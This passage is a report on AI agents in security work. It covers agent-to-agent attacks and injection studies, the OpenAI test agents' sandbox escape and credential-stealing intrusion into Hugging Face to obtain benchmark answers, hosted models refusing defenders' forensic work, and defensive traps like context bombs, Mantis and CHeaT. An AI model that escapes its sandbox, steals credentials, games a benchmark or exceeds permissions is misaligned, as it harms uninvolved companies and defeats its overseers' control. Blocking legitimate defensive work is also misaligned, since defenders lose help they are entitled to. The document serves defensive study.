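Costello and Triedman's team each prepared a text in advance, and the victim's own agents carried out the rest of the attack. In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls "agent session smuggling", in which the attacking agent took part in the conversation. The attack used Agent2Agent, an open standard that lets agents from different organisations work together and remember earlier messages.

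A financial assistant asked a hostile outside research assistant for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The activity log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the answer.

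In a second demonstration, the research assistant used the same kind of exchange to make the financial assistant buy ten shares the user had not asked for. This version assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, perhaps from the first attack.

Unit 42 reports no success rate and had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. It found no flaw in Agent2Agent itself, and any system that lets agents hold long conversations could have the same problem. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. A SOC whose agent consults only other agents inside the company is therefore safer than one whose agent asks outside services about suspicious files, at least until an intruder takes over one of those internal agents.

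Unit 42 suggests having agents prove their identity with signed credentials, which would stop an impostor but not a genuine partner that has turned hostile. It also suggests comparing each message with the user's original request. That might have caught the share purchase, which had nothing to do with news, but a careful attacker could keep the questions on topic. Unit 42 considers it most effective to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence.

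An agent can also judge the facts correctly and still exceed its permissions. Boots (2026) tested this in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* with an agent that had agreed to help another agent with a limited task, such as checking a document. The other agent then asked for something the user had not authorised, such as publishing the document. The first agent tried to exceed its permissions in 43.3% of cases when the request came without further argument, and in 96.7% when the other agent presented the earlier agreement as a reason to comply.

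Despite the appeal to the agreement, the agent still made decisions that the evidence supported. The appeal affected only the agent's attempted actions, which ordinary software could still have blocked. Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, which often overstepped even without the appeal, so a stronger model might do much better. The increase in overstepping still suggests that a defender agent needs more than good judgement about evidence.

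### False witnesses and go-betweens

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit agents that check a claim with their peers before trusting it. The researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents exchanged messages on behalf of their human owners. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, up to the GPT-5 class.

In one test, the attacker controlled three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the victims about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many victims complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with summaries of its private conversations with five partners. Others refused, including one that said agreement among the senders did not prove they had authority.

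In another test, the attacker asked one agent to find out about a second agent's owner. The first agent turned this short request into a friendly questionnaire, and the second revealed its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. The messages the second agent received did not include the attacker's name. A SOC that investigated only that agent would see a conversation between two legitimate agents.

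Microsoft Research gives examples but no success rates, and the platform was not a SOC, but two of the findings bear directly on security work. Some agents passed invented security alerts to their owners, whom the attacker had never contacted. Some agents also became harder to fool after one of them published a set of privacy principles, which others later echoed when they refused attacks that had worked before.

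The fake auditors also show why a second opinion may add little. If two defender agents reach the same conclusion after reading the same content written by the attacker, both are relying on a single source.

### Persuasion and orders in a simulated market

The best comparison of ordinary persuasion with injected orders comes from *Magentic Marketplace*, in which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and dealt with agents representing the businesses. All the data was synthetic, and the study explored how such markets might work rather than testing security.

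In one experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three versions of the text used familiar advertising methods: false credentials, invented popularity (social proof) and fear of the alternatives. Two others contained injected instructions. Although live agents were bargaining, the text did not change during the conversation, so the experiment measured the effect of planted text.

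Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger of the two injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. The dishonest businesses got some extra payments from these models by using false credentials and social proof, but they often got all the payments when they injected instructions.

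Pandey and Bhujang found the opposite with security logs, where false authority fooled gpt-4o-mini and direct orders failed. The orders in the market may have worked because they fitted the agent's job, since a shopping agent has to choose a business anyway. The stronger injection also contained false claims about competitors, so it was partly false evidence.

All the models, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer they received, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 took it every time. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than any other factor the researchers measured. If defender agents have a similar bias, an attacker might do better by supplying the first explanation of an incident than the most convincing one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

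In a later paper from the same group, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics, many based on far-fetched pretexts such as invented treaties. A buyer agent then used these tactics in live bargaining with a seller agent over five turns. As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a loss in 0.2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 bargained against itself without such tactics, it never made a loss in 1,000 rounds.

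Huang and colleagues say the tactics "consistently compromised even frontier models", which is strong wording for a loss rate of one in 200. But at that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers think the models resisted familiar pressure because they had seen it in training, but had not learned to respond to pretexts that a person would find ridiculous. If so, security teams that test agents only with tricks that work on people will miss some of the agents' weaknesses.

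### No public test of a live exchange in a SOC

No known experiment has put an attacker agent and a SOC's defender agent into a live conversation in which each could adapt to the other, and no real case has been confirmed. Hackerbot-claw tried again after Claude refused, but the two never conversed.

The closest work is on fraud and social engineering more generally. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a model plays an impostor who builds trust, applies pressure and changes tactics when the target agent refuses. Some of its attacks combine social pressure with injected instructions. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 simulated dialogues between a scammer model and a victim model, but the scams are consumer fraud. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a simulated target detected a team of attacker agents in each of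 the first three rounds but revealed all three of its secrets in the fifth.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) comes closer to a defender's job by having defensive models judge a suspicious conversation as it unfolds. Its researchers fixed the other side's messages in advance so that every model would face the same evidence. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the attacker cannot react to the defender.

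The gap may exist partly because defender agents rarely need to talk to intruders. They mostly read what intruders leave behind. Conversations become more likely when a company lets an agent answer suspicious emails or run its help desk, or when an intruder takes over an agent that the SOC's own agents consult.

In such a conversation, the attacker could learn from each refusal, but every message would give the defender agent more evidence that something was wrong. A harness could also end the conversation after a few turns.

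## The Hugging Face intrusion: when the defenders' AI refused to help

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its own systems. It gave the evidence to leading commercial models, which refused much of the work. The intruder's ordinary attack commands were enough to trigger the refusals. There is no sign that anyone planted material to cause them, as the people behind GuardBreaker did by putting a forbidden subject in a script.

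### OpenAI's test agents broke in to look for answers

The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

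Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and some looked for the answers elsewhere. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used it to leave one another notes, although they were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, also describes a hack coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

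The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' commands. Between 11 and 13 July, they spread through several internal systems and collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging platform.

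Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and the agents ran every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The break-in was pointless because most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grading software required, but wrongly believed the software would make a further check.

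Hugging Face began its investigation, and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who had attacked or why. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion four days later, when credentials in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

### AI noticed the intrusion and then helped to reconstruct it

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to triage its telemetry, and a combination of signals from that system revealed the break-in.

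The warning seems to have been slow to reach people. Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, which summarises the company's briefing to several hundred security leaders, notes that its systems raised alerts at the wrong severity. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the alert never reached the on-call team. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face's own list of fixes also suggests a delay, since it says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. As with Datadog's BewAIre, which recognised an attack without stopping it, the weak point was the response to the model's verdict.

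Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from what the company called "decoy activity". Hugging Face says this took hours when it would usually take days. According to Evron's notes, the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Both are estimates, since nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

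The intruder had encrypted many of its payloads, and the model that Hugging Face eventually used deciphered most of them. Tech Trenches reports that copying the intruder's decoding method revealed about four times as many leaked secrets as the first automated scan. This was probably the most useful result, because a company needs to know which passwords were stolen to replace them.

### The decoys were probably accidental

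The word "decoy" suggests that the intruder laid false trails on purpose. *Refused at the Worst Moment*, an article by the security vendor Zenity, says the decoys were planted to slow the investigators. Hugging Face's disclosure does not say this, and the company chose the word "decoy" before it knew who the intruder was.

Later evidence points to an accident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published 11 days after the disclosure, lists "hallucinated log artifacts", traces that describe things the model made up, among the signs of an AI attacker. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes in an article for SANS that the agents' monologues had got into the record, along with benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine). He says that the attacker fabricated evidence "without meaning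 to".

The "decoy activity" in the first disclosure most likely refers to the invented traces and stray benchmark code, though none of these accounts says so explicitly. Agents trying to pass a test had little reason to mislead investigators. They did encrypt their payloads, possibly to conceal them, but hiding real evidence is different from inventing false evidence.

The traces worked as false evidence, whether or not they were accidental. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its responders couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits. Lee thinks rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that a model may have partly hallucinated. Rebuilding also protected Hugging Face against mistakes by its own analysis agents, whose error rate nobody has published. If an agent dismissed a real rootkit as benchmark code, rebuilding the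 machine would still have removed it.

Intent still matters to an investigator. A planted decoy suggests that the intruder had something to hide nearby, so the investigator has reason to ask what it was meant to draw attention away from, while asking the same about a hallucinated trace wastes time.

### Why the hosted models blocked the evidence

Hugging Face first tried hosted models, which run on the provider's machines. It later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini).

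To have a model explain the attack, the responders had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, along with exploit code and traces of how the intruder had controlled the hacked machines. Someone who wanted help with a break-in might send much the same material, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers.

It is unclear how many of the refusals came from the models and how many from separate filters around them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had protections against cyber work. A responder might persuade a model by explaining the situation, but a filter that only checks for exploit code would still block the request.

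Providers also have good reason not to trust such explanations. AsiaOne notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into treating their requests as legitimate defensive work. A provider that believed everyone who claimed to be investigating a breach would soon be helping attackers too.

These refusals are harder to avoid than the one GuardBreaker was written to cause. A harness could delete GuardBreaker's comment and still give the model all the working code. But at Hugging Face the objectionable text was the evidence, so deleting it would have left little to analyse.

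Models can also refuse defensive work that involves no attacker-written text. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a software team says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests, including one to scan the team's own program.

### GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released it only in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face ran it on its own hardware, where no provider's filter screened the logs, and the model did the work that the hosted models had refused.

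The move also kept all the attacker data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside Hugging Face's environment. Some of those credentials might still have worked, and sending them to another company would have created one more place from which they could leak, even if that company's model had helped.

Few organisations could have done this in the middle of an incident. Tech Trenches points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and that it owns suitable hardware and employs people who know how to set models up. A smaller company could pay someone else to run an open-weight model, which might avoid the refusals but would again send the logs outside the company.

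### Whether the safeguards were a mistake

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", on infrastructure they control. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further on X, writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions", especially open ones. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

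Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, argues in AsiaOne's report that the safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if they stop legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models. The NCSC's November finding that attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold commercial access supports his point about what attackers can get. So does the UK AI Security Institute's finding, according to Tech Trenches, that safeguards barely interfered when it tested GLM-5.2's attacking skills, which suggests that the model that helped Hugging Face would presumably help an intruder too.

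But the July intrusion is poor evidence that safeguards don't stop attackers, because OpenAI had reduced them for the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product, but if it is even roughly right, removing those guardrails for everyone would make such attacks easier. The more modest advice in Hugging Face's disclosure fits the evidence better than Delangue's post does.

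### Verified access for defenders

Providers have tried to solve the problem by checking who their customers are. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests and helps reverse-engineer compiled programs. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted customers do some security work that its filters otherwise block. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told AsiaOne that providers should move toward vetting customers instead of removing guardrails.

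Both programmes seem to predate the intrusion, so the problem in July was that they did not reach Hugging Face in time. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its programme by 21 July, but only after Hugging Face had begun its forensic work with GLM-5.2. OpenAI also urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic did not immediately respond when reporters asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work.

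Verified access helps most if an organisation applies before it needs the access. As Lee puts it, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Verification also makes an account more valuable to steal. The agents at Hugging Face collected credentials for many of the company's services, and an intruder who did the same at a verified defender might also gain access to a less restricted model. If the provider hosts the model, the defender still has to send evidence outside its own network.

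### A model that refuses less may be easier to manipulate

A model can be good at refusing dangerous requests but bad at ignoring instructions found in a file, or the reverse. Malware analysts benefit from a model that seldom refuses, because a refusal trigger like GuardBreaker's is less likely to stop it. But a developer who has put little effort into refusals may also have put little into resisting injection.

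The evidence for this is thin. In Shah's tests with cloud logs, the open-weight Llama 3.3 issued planted commands far more often than the Claude models did, but so did GPT-4o, a hosted model. Shah ran those tests two months before GLM-5.2 came out. The AI Security Institute's finding is about what GLM-5.2 will agree to do for its user, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats instructions in a log.

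GLM-5.2's success at Hugging Face doesn't settle the matter either, because no account describes text in those logs that was aimed at the defenders' model. The logs did contain comments that read like an agent's reasoning, which could accidentally mislead a model into treating another agent's next step as its own. OpenAI found that the attacking agents sometimes adopted goals from one another's notes. There is no report that GLM-5.2 did anything similar while reading the logs, but an intruder who expected an AI investigator could write such comments deliberately.

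A SOC choosing a backup model therefore needs to test whether it will read exploit code and how it handles planted instructions and false evidence. Running the model in-house keeps the credentials inside the organization, but it can also put a model that reads hostile text on the same network as the systems it helps protect.

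## Defenders plant text to stop attacking agents

Since 2024, researchers have planted text on defenders' systems to mislead attacker agents, waste their time or make them refuse to continue. Most of these traps affect only what the agent does next. A few are designed to give the defender control of the attacker's machine, which is usually a crime.

### Mantis replies to a break-in

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a system that runs decoy services, such as a badly secured file server, alongside the real ones. An honest visitor has no reason to break into a decoy, so Mantis waits until someone does, then inserts text meant for a language model into the decoy's reply.

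A passive version of the text lures the agent into a tarpit, an endless set of fake folders that software creates as the agent opens them. The agent keeps searching, and its operator keeps paying for the model. An active version gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the computer running the agent.

The researchers tested Mantis against three open-source attack agents running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Each had an easily exploited flaw and a secret string, called a flag, which an attacker captures to prove they got in. The researchers ran 45 combinations of agent, model, machine and trap ten times each. The agents captured the flag in 89% of runs without Mantis and in less than 3% with it. In about 95% of the defended runs, Mantis both protected the flag and either trapped the agent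 or took over its machine.

The researchers deliberately chose easy machines. On two harder ones, the agents never succeeded even without Mantis, so stopping every attack there would have shown little about the defence. Mantis mostly failed when an agent made mistakes attacking the decoy, gave up and tried the real service instead. In the tarpit, no agent tried to turn back, although a person would soon have noticed that the folders led nowhere.

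These results are two years old, and Mantis depends on the agent following planted instructions, which developers have since trained models to resist.

### CHeaT relies mostly on false information

Most of the defences in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) give the agent no instructions. The paper groups 15 techniques into six strategies; 11 of the techniques depend on misinformation, and only one needs prompt injection. The researchers also released CHeaT, a tool that plants the text automatically. Unlike Mantis, CHeaT plants everything in advance and doesn't have to detect an attack first.

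The "cloak" techniques hide things from the agent, for example by misreporting a machine's flaws. "Honey" is bait that reveals whether the intruder is a language model or a person. The "trap" techniques are meant to slow or stop the agent by flooding it with false leads, sending it into loops, triggering its safety rules or getting it to run the defender's code.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed 4,233 doctored files, web pages and other items to three attack agents, each running on four models. The techniques worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. This measure was generous because it counted misinformation as successful once it entered the agent's notes, even if the attack still succeeded. Adding injected orders usually made the other techniques less effective, because the models or the services running them noticed the manipulation. Pandey and Bhujang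 found a similar pattern in their tests with logs.

The second experiment tested complete attacks on 11 practice machines. The attacker was PentestGPT, an agent running on GPT-4o, with two professional testers supervising. It attacked each machine three times without any planted text and three times with ten planted items. It never got into a machine that had the planted items, so the researchers claim a 100% success rate for the defense.

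That figure overstates the effect, because the agent also failed to get into four of the 11 machines when they were undefended. A fairer comparison is that it broke in 14 times out of 33 without the planted items and never with them, which is still strong evidence that they worked against PentestGPT. An agent exploring a machine reads many of the planted items, and one serious mistake may be enough to ruin the attack.

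### Context bombs put a refusal trigger inside a canary

Canaries alert the defender to an intruder but don't stop the attack. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) says this worried Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, because of an earlier test of ten models in a cloud account. The best attacker agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave only about eight minutes' warning.

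Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) describes a canary containing text meant to make an AI model refuse its task. When an agent reads the decoy, the defender gets an alarm and the agent's model may refuse to continue. Tracebit borrowed the idea from malware that tries to stop AI analysts. Tracebit says it knows of no earlier defensive use, but triggering a model's safeguards was already one of CHeaT's 15 techniques. Tracebit's contribution was to test the idea on much stronger agents.

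The test took place in an Amazon cloud account that imitated a company's, with about 300 resources and mistakes in its settings that opened ten attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privilege account and orders to explore, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and avoid notice. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Some runs used a clean account, and others used the same account with one added decoy secret that contained a context bomb. These are the averages over 152 runs:

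| What the agent achieved | Clean account | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Completed any attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, got administrator access in 93% of runs without a context bomb and in none with one. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any attack path fell from 80% to 22%.

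The clean account contained no canary, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the refusal trigger from that of the decoy. Most of the effect probably came from the trigger, because ordinary canaries hardly hindered the agents in Tracebit's next experiment.

A more serious limitation is that Tracebit selected triggers that worked on these models. It screened many candidates in a smaller simulation, kept the best, and found that triggers on different subjects stopped different models. A defender seldom knows which model an attacker will use, and a trigger chosen for one model may have no effect on another.

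Tracebit also left out some important models. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that the company had not measured models stripped of their safety rules, so it is unknown how well they attack or whether context bombs affect them. Tracebit had not yet found a reliable way to test OpenAI's models, and it could not test Anthropic's Fable because Fable's safeguards blocked the work. Those safeguards would presumably hinder an attacker too.

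Tracebit has a commercial interest in the results and has since made context bombs an option in its product. It has also published the trigger texts, which lets others check the results but shows attackers what to filter out.

### An October test with seven models

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a larger experiment with 773 runs and seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and Astra. The company now uses "context bomb" for deceptive traps in general, and it tested nine of them, including fake documents and a decoy service that wastes time. It excluded runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the refusal triggers from July would work on the newer models.

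This time the comparison account contained ordinary canaries. Agents had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. They reached at least one in 70 of 71 runs with only the canaries, and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps added. GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models together succeeded in 39 of 40 runs without the traps and in none with them.

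Astra did much better, still reaching an objective in eight of ten runs with all the traps in place. However, its objectives completed per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1, its average time rose from nine minutes to 81, and its average model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77. Ten runs is a small sample, so Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

In July, Tracebit concluded that the strongest agents "fall the hardest". In October, it said it had found more capable models harder to deceive. Both can be true, because a capable model may have stricter safety rules that defenders can exploit with a refusal trigger, and also be better at spotting a false document.

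One of the most effective traps was a false security report that made real targets look like canaries (decoys). With this trap alone, successful runs by GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek fell from 39 out of 40 to two. Some agents treated the warning as true and stopped early, leaving real flaws untouched. Defenders had previously used decoys that looked real, but this trap exploited the agents' tendency to avoid decoys.

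Other traps only delayed the attack. One involving encryption raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from four minutes to 31, but all ten runs still reached it. A delay like that has little value unless someone responds to the alarm within half an hour.

With all nine traps, the model bill per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10 across the six models with complete records, but $31 is still trivial for a criminal group hoping for a large ransom. Tracebit accepts that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and considers stopping them more valuable than raising their costs.

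### Attackers can filter the text or change models

Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) objects that context bombs work only against agents with guardrails, and predicts that more attackers will run guardrail-free models on their own machines. The NCSC's finding that attackers already use cheap open models strengthens this objection.

Some of the July refusals may also have come from the companies running the models. Tracebit reached the Chinese models through Chinese providers, which may apply their own filters. An attacker who ran GLM 5.2 on rented hardware would avoid any such filters, as Hugging Face's responders did when they ran it themselves.

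The objection applies only to refusal triggers. A false document can still mislead a model without safety rules, so CHeaT's misinformation and most of Tracebit's October traps might work on it just as well. Nobody seems to have tested this on models stripped of their safeguards.

An attacker could also filter out the planted text. One reader of Schneier's blog predicted that context bombs would be "very short-lived" because attackers whose agents had stopped would read the logs and add filters. Refusal triggers are probably easy to filter, since passages on forbidden subjects look out of place among a company's passwords.

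Misinformation is harder to filter because it looks like ordinary data. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested eight countermeasures an attacker might use, with GPT-4o as the attacker's model. With no countermeasure, the planted text worked 84% of the time. Adding a warning about traps to the model's standing instructions cut this to 1%, but the model then treated 94% of harmless material as a trap too. Letting several detectors vote gave a better balance. The planted text worked 14% of the time, and the agent rejected a quarter of harmless material.

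The researchers argue that an attacking agent has to trust some of what it reads to make progress, so it will eventually fall for a trap. At 14% per trap, an agent that met ten traps would fall for at least one about 78% of the time, if the traps were independent. But an agent that had recognised one trap might become warier of the rest, and a newer model might tell real data from false better than GPT-4o did.

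Agents can recognise more decoys when they know what to look for, but recognising a trap doesn't always protect them. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), attack agents identified 97% of honeypots (decoy systems) when their instructions described the telltale signs, but only 19% otherwise. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. Similarly, two of the models tested in Friendly Fire ran a program they had found suspicious.

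An attacking agent's suspicion can also help the defender. Cox reports that in Tracebit's earlier test, agents warned of possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. A defender can't write the attacker's instructions, but an attacker who adds such a warning may make the attack less effective.

If attackers keep changing models, defenders would benefit from knowing which one they face. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that identify an attacking agent's model from what the agent writes while trying to obtain something useful to it. The services need no injected instructions, and they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Even when agents tried to hide their identity, their writing contained useful clues. In principle, a defender could use the identification to choose a trap suited to the attacker's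 model, but the researchers tested only the identification.

### The alarm still sounds when the text fails

A canary sets off an alarm when an attacker reads it, whatever text it contains, so filtering out the text afterward doesn't prevent the alarm. In July, no agent in the account with the context bomb completed an attack path without setting off the alarm. Another reader of Schneier's blog, quoting Claude Opus 4.8, said the alert is the only part of the method that still works against attackers without guardrails.

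This is a good reply, but it holds only if the agent touches the canary and somebody acts promptly on the alarm, which seems not to have happened at Hugging Face.

An agent may also find its target without touching any decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model a test system with several decoys and a real leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them and used the real key to export the records.

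Ghifiardi then ran a controlled experiment with another small model and 20 sessions in each condition. The agent stole the records in every session when the leak was open and in none when Ghifiardi closed it, with or without a canary in its place. The canary still detected the agent and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions. In this experiment, fixing the flaw provided all the protection, and the canary helped by identifying the attacker.

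Mantis, CHeaT and context bombs are more useful when attackers exploit flaws that the defender doesn't know about or hasn't had time to fix. Few companies can be confident that they have no such flaws. But a company that plants text instead of fixing a known flaw is relying on an attacker's model to make a mistake.

### The defender's own agents may read the traps

Companies increasingly use agents to manage their cloud accounts, and those agents can read the same secrets as an intruder's agent. A context bomb planted in those secrets could therefore stop a legitimate agent halfway through a repair.

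Tracebit replies that a company can choose triggers that affect other models more than the one it uses. It adds that a legitimate agent usually looks up one particular secret, whereas an intruder's agent is more likely to list and read them all. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. A company that uses Claude could not safely plant a trigger aimed at Claude, although an intruder might well be using Claude too.

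In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but looked elsewhere, found a canary key and used that instead. The system treated it as an intruder and blocked it for 15 minutes. This was one run with a small model, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does undermine the usual assumption that no honest user has any reason to touch a canary. Ghifiardi recommends temporary responses like this block instead of permanent ones.

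Defender agents are at particular risk of being stopped by the planted text. An agent investigating an intrusion might open the canary that raised the alarm, or read a log that contains its text, and then refuse to continue. The SOC could prevent this by keeping a list of its own traps and having the harness replace their contents with a neutral label before they reach the model. The SOC would have to keep the list secret, because an attacker who stole it would know what to avoid.

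Traps could also distort a company's own security tests. If the testing agent stops at a context bomb, it may miss flaws that an intruder who gets past the bomb would find. A careful tester would run the agent once with the traps and once without.

### Taking something from the attacker's machine

A context bomb, a tarpit or a false document stays on the defender's systems until the intruder reads it. Mantis's active version and one of CHeaT's techniques go further and get the agent to run the defender's code on the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues, two of whom had built Mantis, wrote in 2026 that such approaches "can be considered a form of hack-back" and are not generally applicable.

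A less drastic counterattack is to get the agent to hand over a credential from its own machine. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a honeypot that adapts its replies to the agent's actions and is designed to obtain the attacker's API key, the credential through which the attacker pays for the model. The experiments used eight public attack agents with two models each and ran each combination three times.

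The honeypot obtained a key in nine of 48 runs. All nine keys came from two agents, both running DeepSeek models. The agents running Claude never revealed a key, usually because they recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Another agent, Strix, kept its tools in a sandbox that couldn't reach the key, so it couldn't have revealed the key even if its model had tried to comply.

AgentTrap also did little to protect the real target. Attacks on the target succeeded in 95.8% of runs without the honeypot and 79.2% with it, and most of the improvement came from the two agents that gave up keys. The other six agents succeeded in 35 of 36 runs without the honeypot and 33 with it. A fairly ordinary sandbox therefore defeats this kind of counterattack, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese had predicted for Mantis.

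A counterattack can also harm another victim, because intruders often work from machines they have already broken into. During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a successful counterattack might have broken into OpenAI's test systems, and the responders would not have known whose they were until days later.

### The law on hacking back

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Intentionally causing damage by sending code or commands is a separate offence. The Act applies to almost any computer connected to the internet, including many in other countries. It exempts authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims who strike back.

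A defender who used Mantis's active version would probably fail if they argued that the attacker's agent had opened the connection itself, because authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it, and the agent's operator never intended to let the defender in. No reported court decision seems to deal with an agent tricked in this way. A defender who used a captured API key to log in to the attacker's account would face the same problem. It would be safer to report the key to its issuer, which can cancel the key and may know whose it is.

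The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more helpful to defenders because it allows a private organisation to operate "defensive measures" on its own systems. The definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system belonging to someone who has not consented. A context bomb in a decoy secret probably qualifies as a defensive measure, since it ends one session and leaves the attacker's machine intact. Mantis's active version does not, because its purpose is to gain unauthorised access. A tarpit is harder to classify if it runs up a very large bill, particularly if the bill goes to someone whose account the attacker has stolen.

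The 2015 Act expired in September 2025. Congress passed a short extension several weeks later, so a defender who wants to rely on the Act should check that it is still in force.

Some members of Congress have tried to legalise limited counterattacks. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, never became law. It would have given some victims a defence against criminal charges if they notified the FBI first, but the owner of a wrongly targeted machine could still have sued them.

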